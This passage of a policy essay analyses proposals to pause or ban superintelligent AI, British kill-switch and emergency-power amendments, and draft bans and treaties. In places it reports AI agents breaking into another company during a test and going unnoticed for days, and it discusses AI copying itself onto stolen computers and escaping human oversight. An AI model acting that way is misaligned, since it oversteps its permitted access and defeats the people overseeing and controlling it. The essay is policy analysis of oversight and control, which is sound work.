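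The statement also doesn't make clear what it would ban. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's definition says "most". A system that beat everyone at two-thirds of such tasks would be superintelligent only by Hardin's definition. The word has since become even less precise in Washington. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an executive order of September 2026 told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

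Even with an agreed definition of superintelligence, a ban has to stop people before they build it, so somebody must decide which earlier steps to forbid. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, interprets the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. That interpretation is sensible, but AI companies and their critics would disagree about how likely a given action is to have that result.

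The conditions for lifting the ban are also unclear. The institute does not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or whether a few prominent dissenters could keep the ban in place. Public buy-in could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the public could mean one country's population or the world's. The statement also does not name any government, penalty or inspector. Other organizations have drafted bills and treaties that try to settle such questions.

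The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result. Only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development of AI, but the rest would include anyone who was unsure or wanted light regulation.

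### The institute and the White House in 2026

In 2026 the institute kept collecting signatures for the prohibition while working for much smaller, routine reforms. According to Hardin and the institute's other announcements, in February it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules. In March it agreed to help Florida's government train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

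The institute also grades AI companies on safety. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the institute's July 2026 index. The graders found that companies that had promised to pause if their systems neared dangerous capabilities had quietly dropped the promise.

Some of those companies' own staff wanted to regain the option of slowing down. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reported that over 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter to the American government in July. They asked it to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, because society "may need the option to buy time". They were asking for less than the institute had in 2023, since developing such tools is routine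 and a government could do it without ever ordering a pause.

The letter came just after OpenAI admitted that its experimental agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A reporter asked Trump about the break-in and about calls for regulation. He said his administration was looking at controls, but the United States had to stay ahead of China. He said of the companies, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work."

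By September the heads of the companies were asking for restrictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that developers should slow down until safeguards caught up, and that the best way to do this was to regulate every leading American company and require outside audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who by then ran a competitor, xAI, both said they agreed. The industry had come to support compulsory audits, which the institute had recommended in April 2023.

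The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls on models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
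- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an outside auditor to check them independently;
- a committee of the company's board to read the audits and see that managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points to the wording "we believe each company should implement", which nobody could prove a company had broken. The audits are also weaker than those in *Policymaking in the Pause*. Under the institute's scheme, a company could not release a high-risk system without the auditor's certificate, whereas the accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board.

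The accord also has nothing on slowing down, which the companies had requested two weeks before. The psychologist Gary Marcus noticed the omission, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported. The accord does allow that governments may one day turn its four steps into law. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

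### Were the letters securitizing moves?

In the Copenhagen School's theory, a speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a valued thing, an audience accepts the claim, and rule-breaking measures follow. The institute and its signatories are clearly the speaker, but their claim is less clear, at least in 2023, when the letter raised the danger to civilization as a question and did not mention extinction. The 2025 statement mentions "potential human extinction" at the end of a list that also includes economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties.

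The 2023 letter was addressed first to companies. They could agree to stop their own work, but they could not give a government permission to break its rules, so they were not an audience in the theory's sense. They also refused to pause. In May 2023 the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, because executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

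The public and legislators are a more likely audience, and some of them have accepted the claim, including most Americans in the institute's poll. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. But neither she nor the public controls the executive branch, which could act fastest and has rejected the idea.

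The measures that followed the pause letter broke no rules. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation, and listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and "emergency White House meetings". However urgent those meetings were, they were not a use of emergency powers. The list may also give the letter too much credit, since the EU had proposed its law in 2021 and the institute used the draft as a model in April 2023.

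The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement therefore look like weak securitizing moves. They claim a grave danger and demand urgent action, but they do not ask anyone to set the law aside. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which requires only that a securitization enable a call for exceptional measures, might cover them, but it would also cover much ordinary campaigning. *Policymaking in the Pause* is closer to what Corry called riskification. Its proposals for audits, liability and chip monitoring would change the conditions in which AI could do harm, and they do not require an enemy.

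The White House accepted a different security claim, that the United States must not lose to China. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, cites an executive order of November 2025 that compared the urgency of the task to that of the Manhattan Project. Trump also used the rivalry with China as a reason not to restrict AI companies. Wæver had warned that people in power decide what counts as a security problem, and here they used the language of security against the institute's proposals. The institute had helped spread this language in 2025 by telling the White House that its advice would preserve American "dominance".

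### Criticisms and replies

The most practical criticism of a pause is that nobody could enforce it. The 2023 signatories wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one. *Policymaking in the Pause* answered that governments can monitor the hardware more easily than the data or the researchers, because training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips running for months, and few companies make such chips. The institute admitted that Chinese companies had already avoided American export controls by renting computing power from cloud providers, and that better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. Its 2025 advice, which includes chips that report their location and need regular permission to run, deals with the first problem much better than the second.

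Other critics see talk of future catastrophe as a distraction from the harm that AI already does. The institute can reply that *Policymaking in the Pause* discusses discrimination in credit scoring, voice-cloning scams and an innocent person's arrest after a facial recognition error, and that its rules on audits and liability would apply to systems already in use. This is a good defence of the policy papers but a weaker one of the letters, because someone who cared only about present harms could support most of the seven recommendations and still see no reason to sign a statement about superintelligence.

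Another worry is that safety rules help the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win regulations that act as a "moat" against competitors. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. The institute's connection to Musk is awkward here, because he paid for its first research grants and was still an adviser in 2025, when his company was competing with OpenAI.

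In 2025 the institute asked for tougher antitrust enforcement, which would hurt the largest companies. Its policy director also argued, in *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), that AI companies lobby against regulation while talking about safety in public. Such lobbying is evidence against the idea that safety rules are an industry plot, but a company could still oppose most rules and support the few that suit it. A ban on superintelligence is harder to explain this way, since the largest companies are trying to build it.

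The hardest objection to a ban is that if the United States stopped and China did not, China might build superintelligence first. Brakel says it is an exaggeration to describe regulation as surrender to China. He is probably right about audits and liability, which would slow American companies only a little, but that reasoning does not extend to a long ban. Tegmark replies that a race to build human-level AI is a "suicide race", because the winner would lose control of what it had built. According to gcoleman86, he puts the probability that a future superintelligence would escape human control at over 90 per cent.

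The disagreement depends mostly on whether anyone could control such a system. If Tegmark is right that no one could, a country gains nothing by building it first, and an American ban would make sense even if China refused to join, although it would not remove the danger. If control is fairly likely, stopping alone could give a rival a decisive advantage, and only an agreement that included China would be safe. The institute's 2025 advice makes such an agreement harder to reach, because it would keep America's best models from rival governments, and China might be less willing to accept limits on its AI from a country that did this.

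## Emergency powers over AI: the British proposals of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for emergency powers over AI companies, which it had not done when it proposed a chief risk officer for Britain in 2021. In 2026 ControlAI, whose main aim is a ban on superintelligence, worked with a Labour MP on a clause that would let ministers shut down data centres. The government refused to create a shutdown power but later proposed a power to investigate AI incidents.

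### The 2025 report on AI security incidents

The centre published *Preparing for AI security incidents* during the governing Labour Party's annual conference. Ministers were preparing an AI bill but had not announced its contents, and the centre hoped the bill would include the report's 34 proposals. The report covers emergencies including a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure, according to TIME, which saw it before publication.

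The centre modelled its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the report, lists four objectives:

1. *Anticipation.* The government would secure information about threats from the most advanced AI, so that officials could assess the risks and plan for particular scenarios.
2. *Prevention.* The government and companies would take proportionate measures against threats they already knew about.
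3. *Preparation.* Officials would regularly test how the whole of society would respond, and leading AI companies would take part.
4. *Response.* Ministers would have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly in an acute incident.

The emergency powers come under the fourth objective. Ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Suppose criminals were using a commercial model to break into hospital networks. Officials might demand records of the accounts involved, then order the company to block those accounts. If the criminals kept opening new ones, ministers could order the company to withdraw the model from British users until it had fixed the problem.

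Without such powers, the government would depend largely on companies' voluntary commitments, which the centre called "imperfect and fragile". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might need action within hours and find that the levers they pulled were "not really attached to anything". He also thought it unwise to rely on 20- or 50-year-old laws not written with AI in mind. The 20-year-old law is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act.

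The centre's claim that the government "does not have the necessary powers" seems slightly too strong. A cyber attack that cut off electricity, communications or health services could count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act, and the Act's powers are broad enough that ministers could probably order a British data centre to shut down. But they would have to write the emergency regulations during the crisis, and they could not have used the Act's emergency powers beforehand to make the company install the necessary equipment or practise using it. The case for a new law is therefore mainly that it would let ministers act faster and make companies prepare in advance.

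Shaffer Shane presented preparedness as a second-best policy that meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". TIME contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates individual models and has annoyed the American government. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because prevention is one of the centre's four objectives and some of its proposals would bind companies even when there is no emergency.

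The powers to direct companies and restrict access would be contingent emergency powers if the bill defined an acute incident and made ministers' response subject to limits and review. The centre's other main proposals are routine reforms, including compulsory reporting of serious incidents, regular exercises and a national AI Security Strategy like the one for biological security.

The centre asked for more in 2025, when ministers were preparing an AI bill, than it had in 2021. It may have hidden its real demands in 2021, or it may have changed its view as AI became far more capable. The timing is equally consistent with both explanations.

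### Reporting AI incidents

Ministers can use emergency powers only against incidents they know about. The centre had already asked the government in 2024 for a system to collect reports of harm from AI. According to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, the system would monitor how AI was causing real-world safety risks, coordinate the response to major incidents and carry out investigations.

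This first proposal covered much more than security. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists incidents that the technology department might otherwise miss, including failures of AI in public services, discrimination by widely used models, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. By 2025 the centre was concentrating on serious security incidents, which companies would have to report quickly so that the government could respond. This later proposal would do little about harms such as bad advice from an AI therapist.

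The centre has since begun looking for incidents itself. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a copy of the centre's web page, describes a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" from February 2026, meant to detect and analyse worrying behaviour by AI systems acting on their own. An outside observer can find only what users and companies make public, so the observatory cannot replace a legal duty to report incidents.

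### The kill switch amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the 2018 rules that require Britain's critical services to protect their computer networks, and extends them to data centres and more IT suppliers. In May 2026 the Bill was at report stage in the House of Commons, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. At this stage MPs can propose changes to the text.

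Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a clause on "last-resort powers". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on it. Eleven other MPs added their names, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the full text.

The clause would not have created the shutdown power directly. It would have allowed ministers to create one by regulation, so a government that disliked the idea could have left the clause unused. Under those regulations, a Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would first need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

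1. Something had compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system.
2. An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to the problem, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
3. The problem posed a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is far lower than a global catastrophe, and a long power cut in one region might meet it. If criminals used a chatbot to plan the attack that caused the power cut, the clause could also cover the chatbot, even though it had done only what they asked.

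Yet the clause might miss the incidents that most worry ControlAI. It covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. An experimental system that escaped from a laboratory before release would probably not be covered. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so a similar escape from a British data centre might not have triggered the power. This gap may be a drafting mistake, because the clause's rules on equipment and drills apply to data centres that train AI.

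Under those rules, operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking any of these rules would be an offence.

The clause also allowed for a second power, to enforce the rules. A minister who reasonably believed that an operator had committed an offence, or might be about to, could close the premises or turn off the systems. Read literally, this power did not require an emergency, so a minister could have closed a data centre that was about to miss a drill. The regulations could have narrowed the power but did not have to.

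Operators could have appealed against the use of this second power. The minister would have had to give written reasons and tell the operator about the right to apply to the High Court, which could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones, or ordered compensation. The clause gave no such right to an operator who obeyed the original shutdown order. That operator could still have asked for judicial review, but a judge in an ordinary review decides whether a minister acted lawfully, not whether the shutdown was a good idea, and seldom awards compensation.

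Parliament would have received a report on any shutdown within seven days, and the minister would have had to try to arrange a debate in each House. A report on possible causes of AI emergencies would also have been due every six months. The clause mentions "superintelligent AI" only in the list of subjects for this six-monthly report, as an example of systems that could compromise national security and escape human oversight, and the shutdown power does not depend on the term. ControlAI exaggerates when it says the amendment defines superintelligence and could have been the first law to do so.

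### Comparison with the Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers a much broader power than Sobel's clause does, but controls it more tightly. Emergency regulations must be proportionate to the emergency, and ministers may make them only if existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to return early to consider them.

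| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | A Secretary of State |
| Trigger | An event, under way or about to happen, that threatens serious damage to welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens security | A compromised network, to which an AI system has contributed, that poses a "catastrophic risk" |
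| What ministers can do | Almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, with some exceptions | Shut down data centres or AI systems |
| Duration | 30 days at most, though ministers can make new regulations | No fixed limit; the operator must meet conditions before restarting |
| Parliament | Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them; the Houses can also amend or cancel them | A report within seven days and a debate, but no vote |
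| Courts | Can strike down regulations, including for breaches of human rights | High Court can cancel enforcement action and order compensation; ordinary judicial review of the shutdown order |

The table leaves out the powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed. They were meant for a bill that ministers had not yet published, so there is no statutory wording to compare.

Sobel's trigger is stricter in one respect, because something must already have gone wrong with a network before a minister could use the clause. Global Shield Australia wanted the Australian government to be able to use its last-resort powers on a forecast alone. But direct intervention under the Australian law needs the agreement of two ministers, while Sobel would have left the decision to one.

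The shutdown power is a contingent emergency power because the clause defines the emergency in advance and courts could review any shutdown. Its main weakness as a contingent power is the lack of a time limit. A data centre could stay closed long after the danger had passed if ministers and the operator disagreed about the conditions for restarting. A 30-day limit and a vote in both Houses would fix most of this problem.

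The drills, equipment and reports are routine reforms. So is the power to close a data centre for breaking the rules, which resembles a fire inspector's power to close an unsafe building. But closing a data centre over a missed drill would be far too harsh a penalty.

### What happened to the proposals

In May 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the MPs supported a kill switch, but the government had not endorsed the clause. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated new clauses to the Bill on 16 June. The Bill went to the House of Lords without the power Sobel had proposed.

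Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again in early September with an amendment that would also have let the government shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. He called it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Hugging Face attack had made the idea seem less hypothetical. In the same weeks, two researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

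The government rejected the amendment on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials were still considering narrower measures against the most serious risks.

This episode comes closer to the Copenhagen School's idea of a securitizing move than the Future of Life Institute's letters do, because people warned of a threat to human survival and politicians asked for an emergency power. But Clement-Jones mostly cited the danger to national infrastructure, which a minister could accept without believing that AI might kill everyone. The government, the audience that mattered most, was not persuaded in either case.

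Other peers proposed routine reforms. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and one by Lord Birt for a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Officials would settle the details after consulting the industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave a more worried account of what appears to be the same clause. She wrote that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

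MPs debated the change in late November. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the government could gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Companies would not have to report near misses. Miller thinks this is a mistake, because near misses give early warning. His company monitors AI agents, so he would benefit from stricter rules, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a similar case for reporting in 2024.

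The government had therefore moved toward one of the three powers the centre requested in 2025, the power to obtain information, but had not accepted the other two. The reform is routine, though it could compel companies to provide information. The centre may have influenced the decision, but Miller says people widely attribute the change to the Hugging Face attack.

By the start of December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to go further. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails". One is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", which could mean that companies must be able to stop their own systems, or that governments must be able to. If Burnham meant governments, his ministers would need something like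 the power they had rejected in September.

The United States has its own proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Fadilpašić described in September as at an early stage. "Kill switch" can refer to two measures. A rule requiring companies to build an off-switch, like the one the Future of Life Institute recommended to the White House in 2025, would be a routine reform. A law letting officials use the switch would be a contingent emergency power if it defined the emergency and limited what officials could do.

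### Abuse, foreign models and collateral damage

A minister could abuse a shutdown power while claiming to follow the rules. Suppose foreign hackers used an AI service to break into a ministry's network shortly before an election, and the data centre running that service also hosted the websites of newspapers and opposition parties. A minister could claim that national security was at serious risk and close the whole data centre. Parliament might receive the explanation a week later. The courts could intervene if the minister had no reasonable grounds, but judges tend to defer to ministers on national security, and the election might be over before they ruled.

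Sobel's clause gives some protection against this, particularly through the duty to report to Parliament. But under the second power, only the operator or provider would receive written reasons and notice of the right to go to court, so the newspapers, as customers of the data centre, would receive neither. The risk would be smaller if ministers could close a whole data centre only when shutting down a single AI system was not enough.

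The government's objection was about models abroad. Many of the AI systems British people use run on computers in other countries, which a British minister can't order to stop. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* adds that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's version deals with models abroad better than Sobel's, because it applies to companies instead of buildings. A company with British customers could block access from Britain even if its computers were in Texas.

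The government is right that blocking access would not help against attackers outside Britain, or against an AI agent that had copied itself onto stolen computers. But its objection is hard to reconcile with its own October amendment. If ministers think they can inspect foreign AI companies, they can hardly say that those companies are beyond the reach of British law. Their better argument is that it is easier to get information from a company than to make it obey an order, because a company that would hand over a report might refuse to switch off a profitable product.

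A shutdown could also do more damage than the incident it was meant to stop. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organizations run thousands of connected models and services, so turning everything off would halt the business. The article argues that it would be better to know which passwords and networks each AI agent can use, so that the organization can withdraw one agent's access without affecting anything else.

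Recent cyber attacks indicate how much an outage can cost. Marks & Spencer lost about £300 million in profit after an attack stopped its online orders for weeks, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan when another closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month. A data centre that served many companies could cause similar losses if it stayed shut while its operator completed the steps required for a restart. But an attack that a shutdown could have stopped might cost as much, so these figures are a better argument for using the power carefully than for not having it.

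The ThoughtSpot executive is also right that an emergency power would not have prevented the accidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, which came from badly configured tests. But the power is meant for incidents that are already under way and that the company cannot or will not stop. The Hugging Face case suggests a more serious problem, which is that a minister may not know there is an incident to stop. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, and until then a minister with a kill switch would have had no reason to use it. This is a good argument for starting with monitoring and incident reports.

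### Why write the powers in advance?

Supporters of emergency powers can reply that a government facing a disaster will act whether or not it has suitable powers. A law written in calm conditions gives ministers a procedure to follow and judges a standard to hold them to. Without one, ministers may stretch an old law or rush a new one through. Parliament passed a law allowing indefinite detention within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, and the Law Lords did not rule against it until 2004.

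Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that British officials could not have designed or carried out the War Book of 1939, the government's plan for going to war, without existing emergency powers and earlier plans dating back to 1911. This is good evidence that powers and plans work better when officials prepare them together, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests. But it doesn't show that prepared powers restrain a government, since wartime ministers used theirs very widely, including to detain people without trial.

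Covid-19 is a better test of restraint, and the safeguards in the Civil Contingencies Act failed it because ministers could use a looser law. They made most of the lockdown rules under public health law, which has an urgent procedure that let them bring regulations into force immediately and wait up to 28 days for Parliament's approval, not counting its holidays. The Civil Contingencies Act would have given them seven days.

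The same thing could happen with a kill switch. Today a minister who wanted to close a data centre in an AI emergency might have to use the Civil Contingencies Act and win a vote in both Houses within a week. Sobel's clause would let the minister do it with no vote and no time limit. Because the Act allows emergency regulations only when existing law is inadequate, the new power could even prevent ministers from using the Act's stricter procedure. A shutdown power would restrain ministers only if its limits were at least as strict as the Act's.

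## Draft laws and treaties to ban superintelligence

ControlAI has drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, two members of Congress have introduced one in the United States, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a model treaty with the same aim. Each text combines a prohibition with ordinary regulation. The treaty would also let its members attack data centres in countries that have not joined.

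### A single laboratory for the world

An early plan came from Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper for ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture. It carries a 2025 date, but he wrote it for the governments attending Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. He made three proposals:

1. *A Multinational AGI Consortium.* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across cognitive tasks. The consortium would be a closed, highly secure laboratory, and the only place in the world allowed to develop it.
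2. *A global cap on computing power.* Nobody else could train a system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, so the total measures how much computation went into the training.
3. *Safety tests before critical experiments.* A company working below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would first have to show a regulator that the risk was acceptably low.

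Some AI companies had promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities during development. Miotti objected that this lets development continue until somebody finds a danger, whereas a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to prove its safety first. He admitted that AI experts do not know how to prove that a system is safe. A regulator who required this proof would have to refuse every application until they learned how.

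Governments would also build a "kill switch", a system to detect an AI emergency and quickly stop a model's training or use. They would practise with it, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Countries that stayed out of the consortium would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips, but Miotti did not propose force.

He wanted most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they did not. He suggested that the American or British government could start by ordering a national cap. Like the moratorium the Future of Life Institute requested from President Trump, such an order would be an exceptional measure if no law allowed it.

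The plan would have let the consortium continue towards building AGI once its scientists and world leaders thought it safe. ControlAI later dropped this exemption. Its British bill binds the government as well as companies.

### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

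Under this definition, a court would not have to compare a machine's mind with a person's, but the definition doesn't fit the usual meaning of superintelligence well. It would exclude a system that outperformed every scientist but could not get past the authorities, and it might include a specialized hacking program.

Since the aim is to stop people before they build such a system, the bill also covers three kinds of "precursor":

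- *Resources* that developers need in measurable quantities. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one.
- *Skills* that an AI system can use without meaningful human direction. The list must include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology.
- *Accelerants*, or goals that would bring superintelligence much closer. The first is AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves.

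The bill's rules on skills apply much more widely than its title suggests. Suppose a London company trains a model to run online shops, and it becomes noticeably better at earning money without supervision. If the company intended this, it may have committed the offence of developing superintelligence, because the bill treats improving a precursor skill as "facilitating" development. If the improvement was accidental, a court would presume that there had been a substantial risk, then consider whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. The people responsible could face life in prison, even though the model is not superintelligent.

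Under the ban on automated research, a company could still let an AI system propose an experiment if a person approved the design beforehand, but it could not let the system run a long series of experiments of its own choosing.

Companies that broke the main ban would pay up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models and equipment and normally order their destruction. An employee who took part would be as guilty as the company unless they could show that they had not intended to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer would find this hard to prove, although judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing.

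Large suppliers of computing power would record who used it, how much they used and why, and report anyone they suspected of breaking the law. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for the listed skills. Ministers would explain to Parliament why these precautions were adequate and no wider than necessary, and review that explanation every six months. These are routine reforms, though they require companies to do a lot.

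The Home Secretary would have two ways to stop a company's work. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the rules, or is likely to, and that its work could contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction requires a reasonable belief that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if no one suspects the company of wrongdoing. A direction lasts six months at most, but the minister can renew it repeatedly without a parliamentary vote, by reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons.

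The emergency direction is a contingent emergency power with loose limits. By comparison, regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days. The bill also has no appeals clause, so a company would have to rely on judicial review. This is surprising because the kill-switch amendment that ControlAI worked on in the same year gave operators a right to challenge some orders in the High Court. The draft also attaches the fine for ignoring the precautions to the wrong subsection, so read literally, that offence has no penalty.

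Alex Sobel, the MP behind the kill-switch amendment, introduced the bill in the House of Commons in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Sobel's main argument was about national sovereignty. He told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

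The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI says a treaty should include ways to "induce" other countries to join, but does not specify them. Ministers would have to plan how the armed forces would respond if someone built superintelligence abroad. Such planning is routine, and the bill does not authorize an attack.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers systems that could disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the American government. The second covers systems that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

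The second definition would cover a system that merely equalled people at many kinds of work, and a prosecutor could argue that some AI already on sale does. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, instead describes a system that "exceeds" people across "most domains", a difference that could determine which companies had to close.

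The bill would stop all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. The pause would have no fixed end, and its length would depend on how quickly the executive set up the department. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by neglecting the department, or shorten it by approving weak rules.

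Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it had little chance of passing in a Congress with a Republican majority.

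### A treaty between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the proposals. This model treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI clever enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They present the treaty's fifteen articles as an example for negotiators and call the numbers their best guesses.

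The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and both would have to consent to the council's decisions. A technical body would manage the details. The limits on training would depend on the amount of computation used.

| Training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
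| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for safety tests, medicine, self-driving cars and similar uses |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, to modify a model that already exists | Ban |

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is the same as Miotti's and lower than the amount used to train some existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. People could keep using these models but not substantially improve them.

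Inspectors would monitor chips because they cannot see a calculation from outside. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but inspectors would use cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic to check whether anyone was training a forbidden model. If the technical body could not tell, the chips would have to be switched off.

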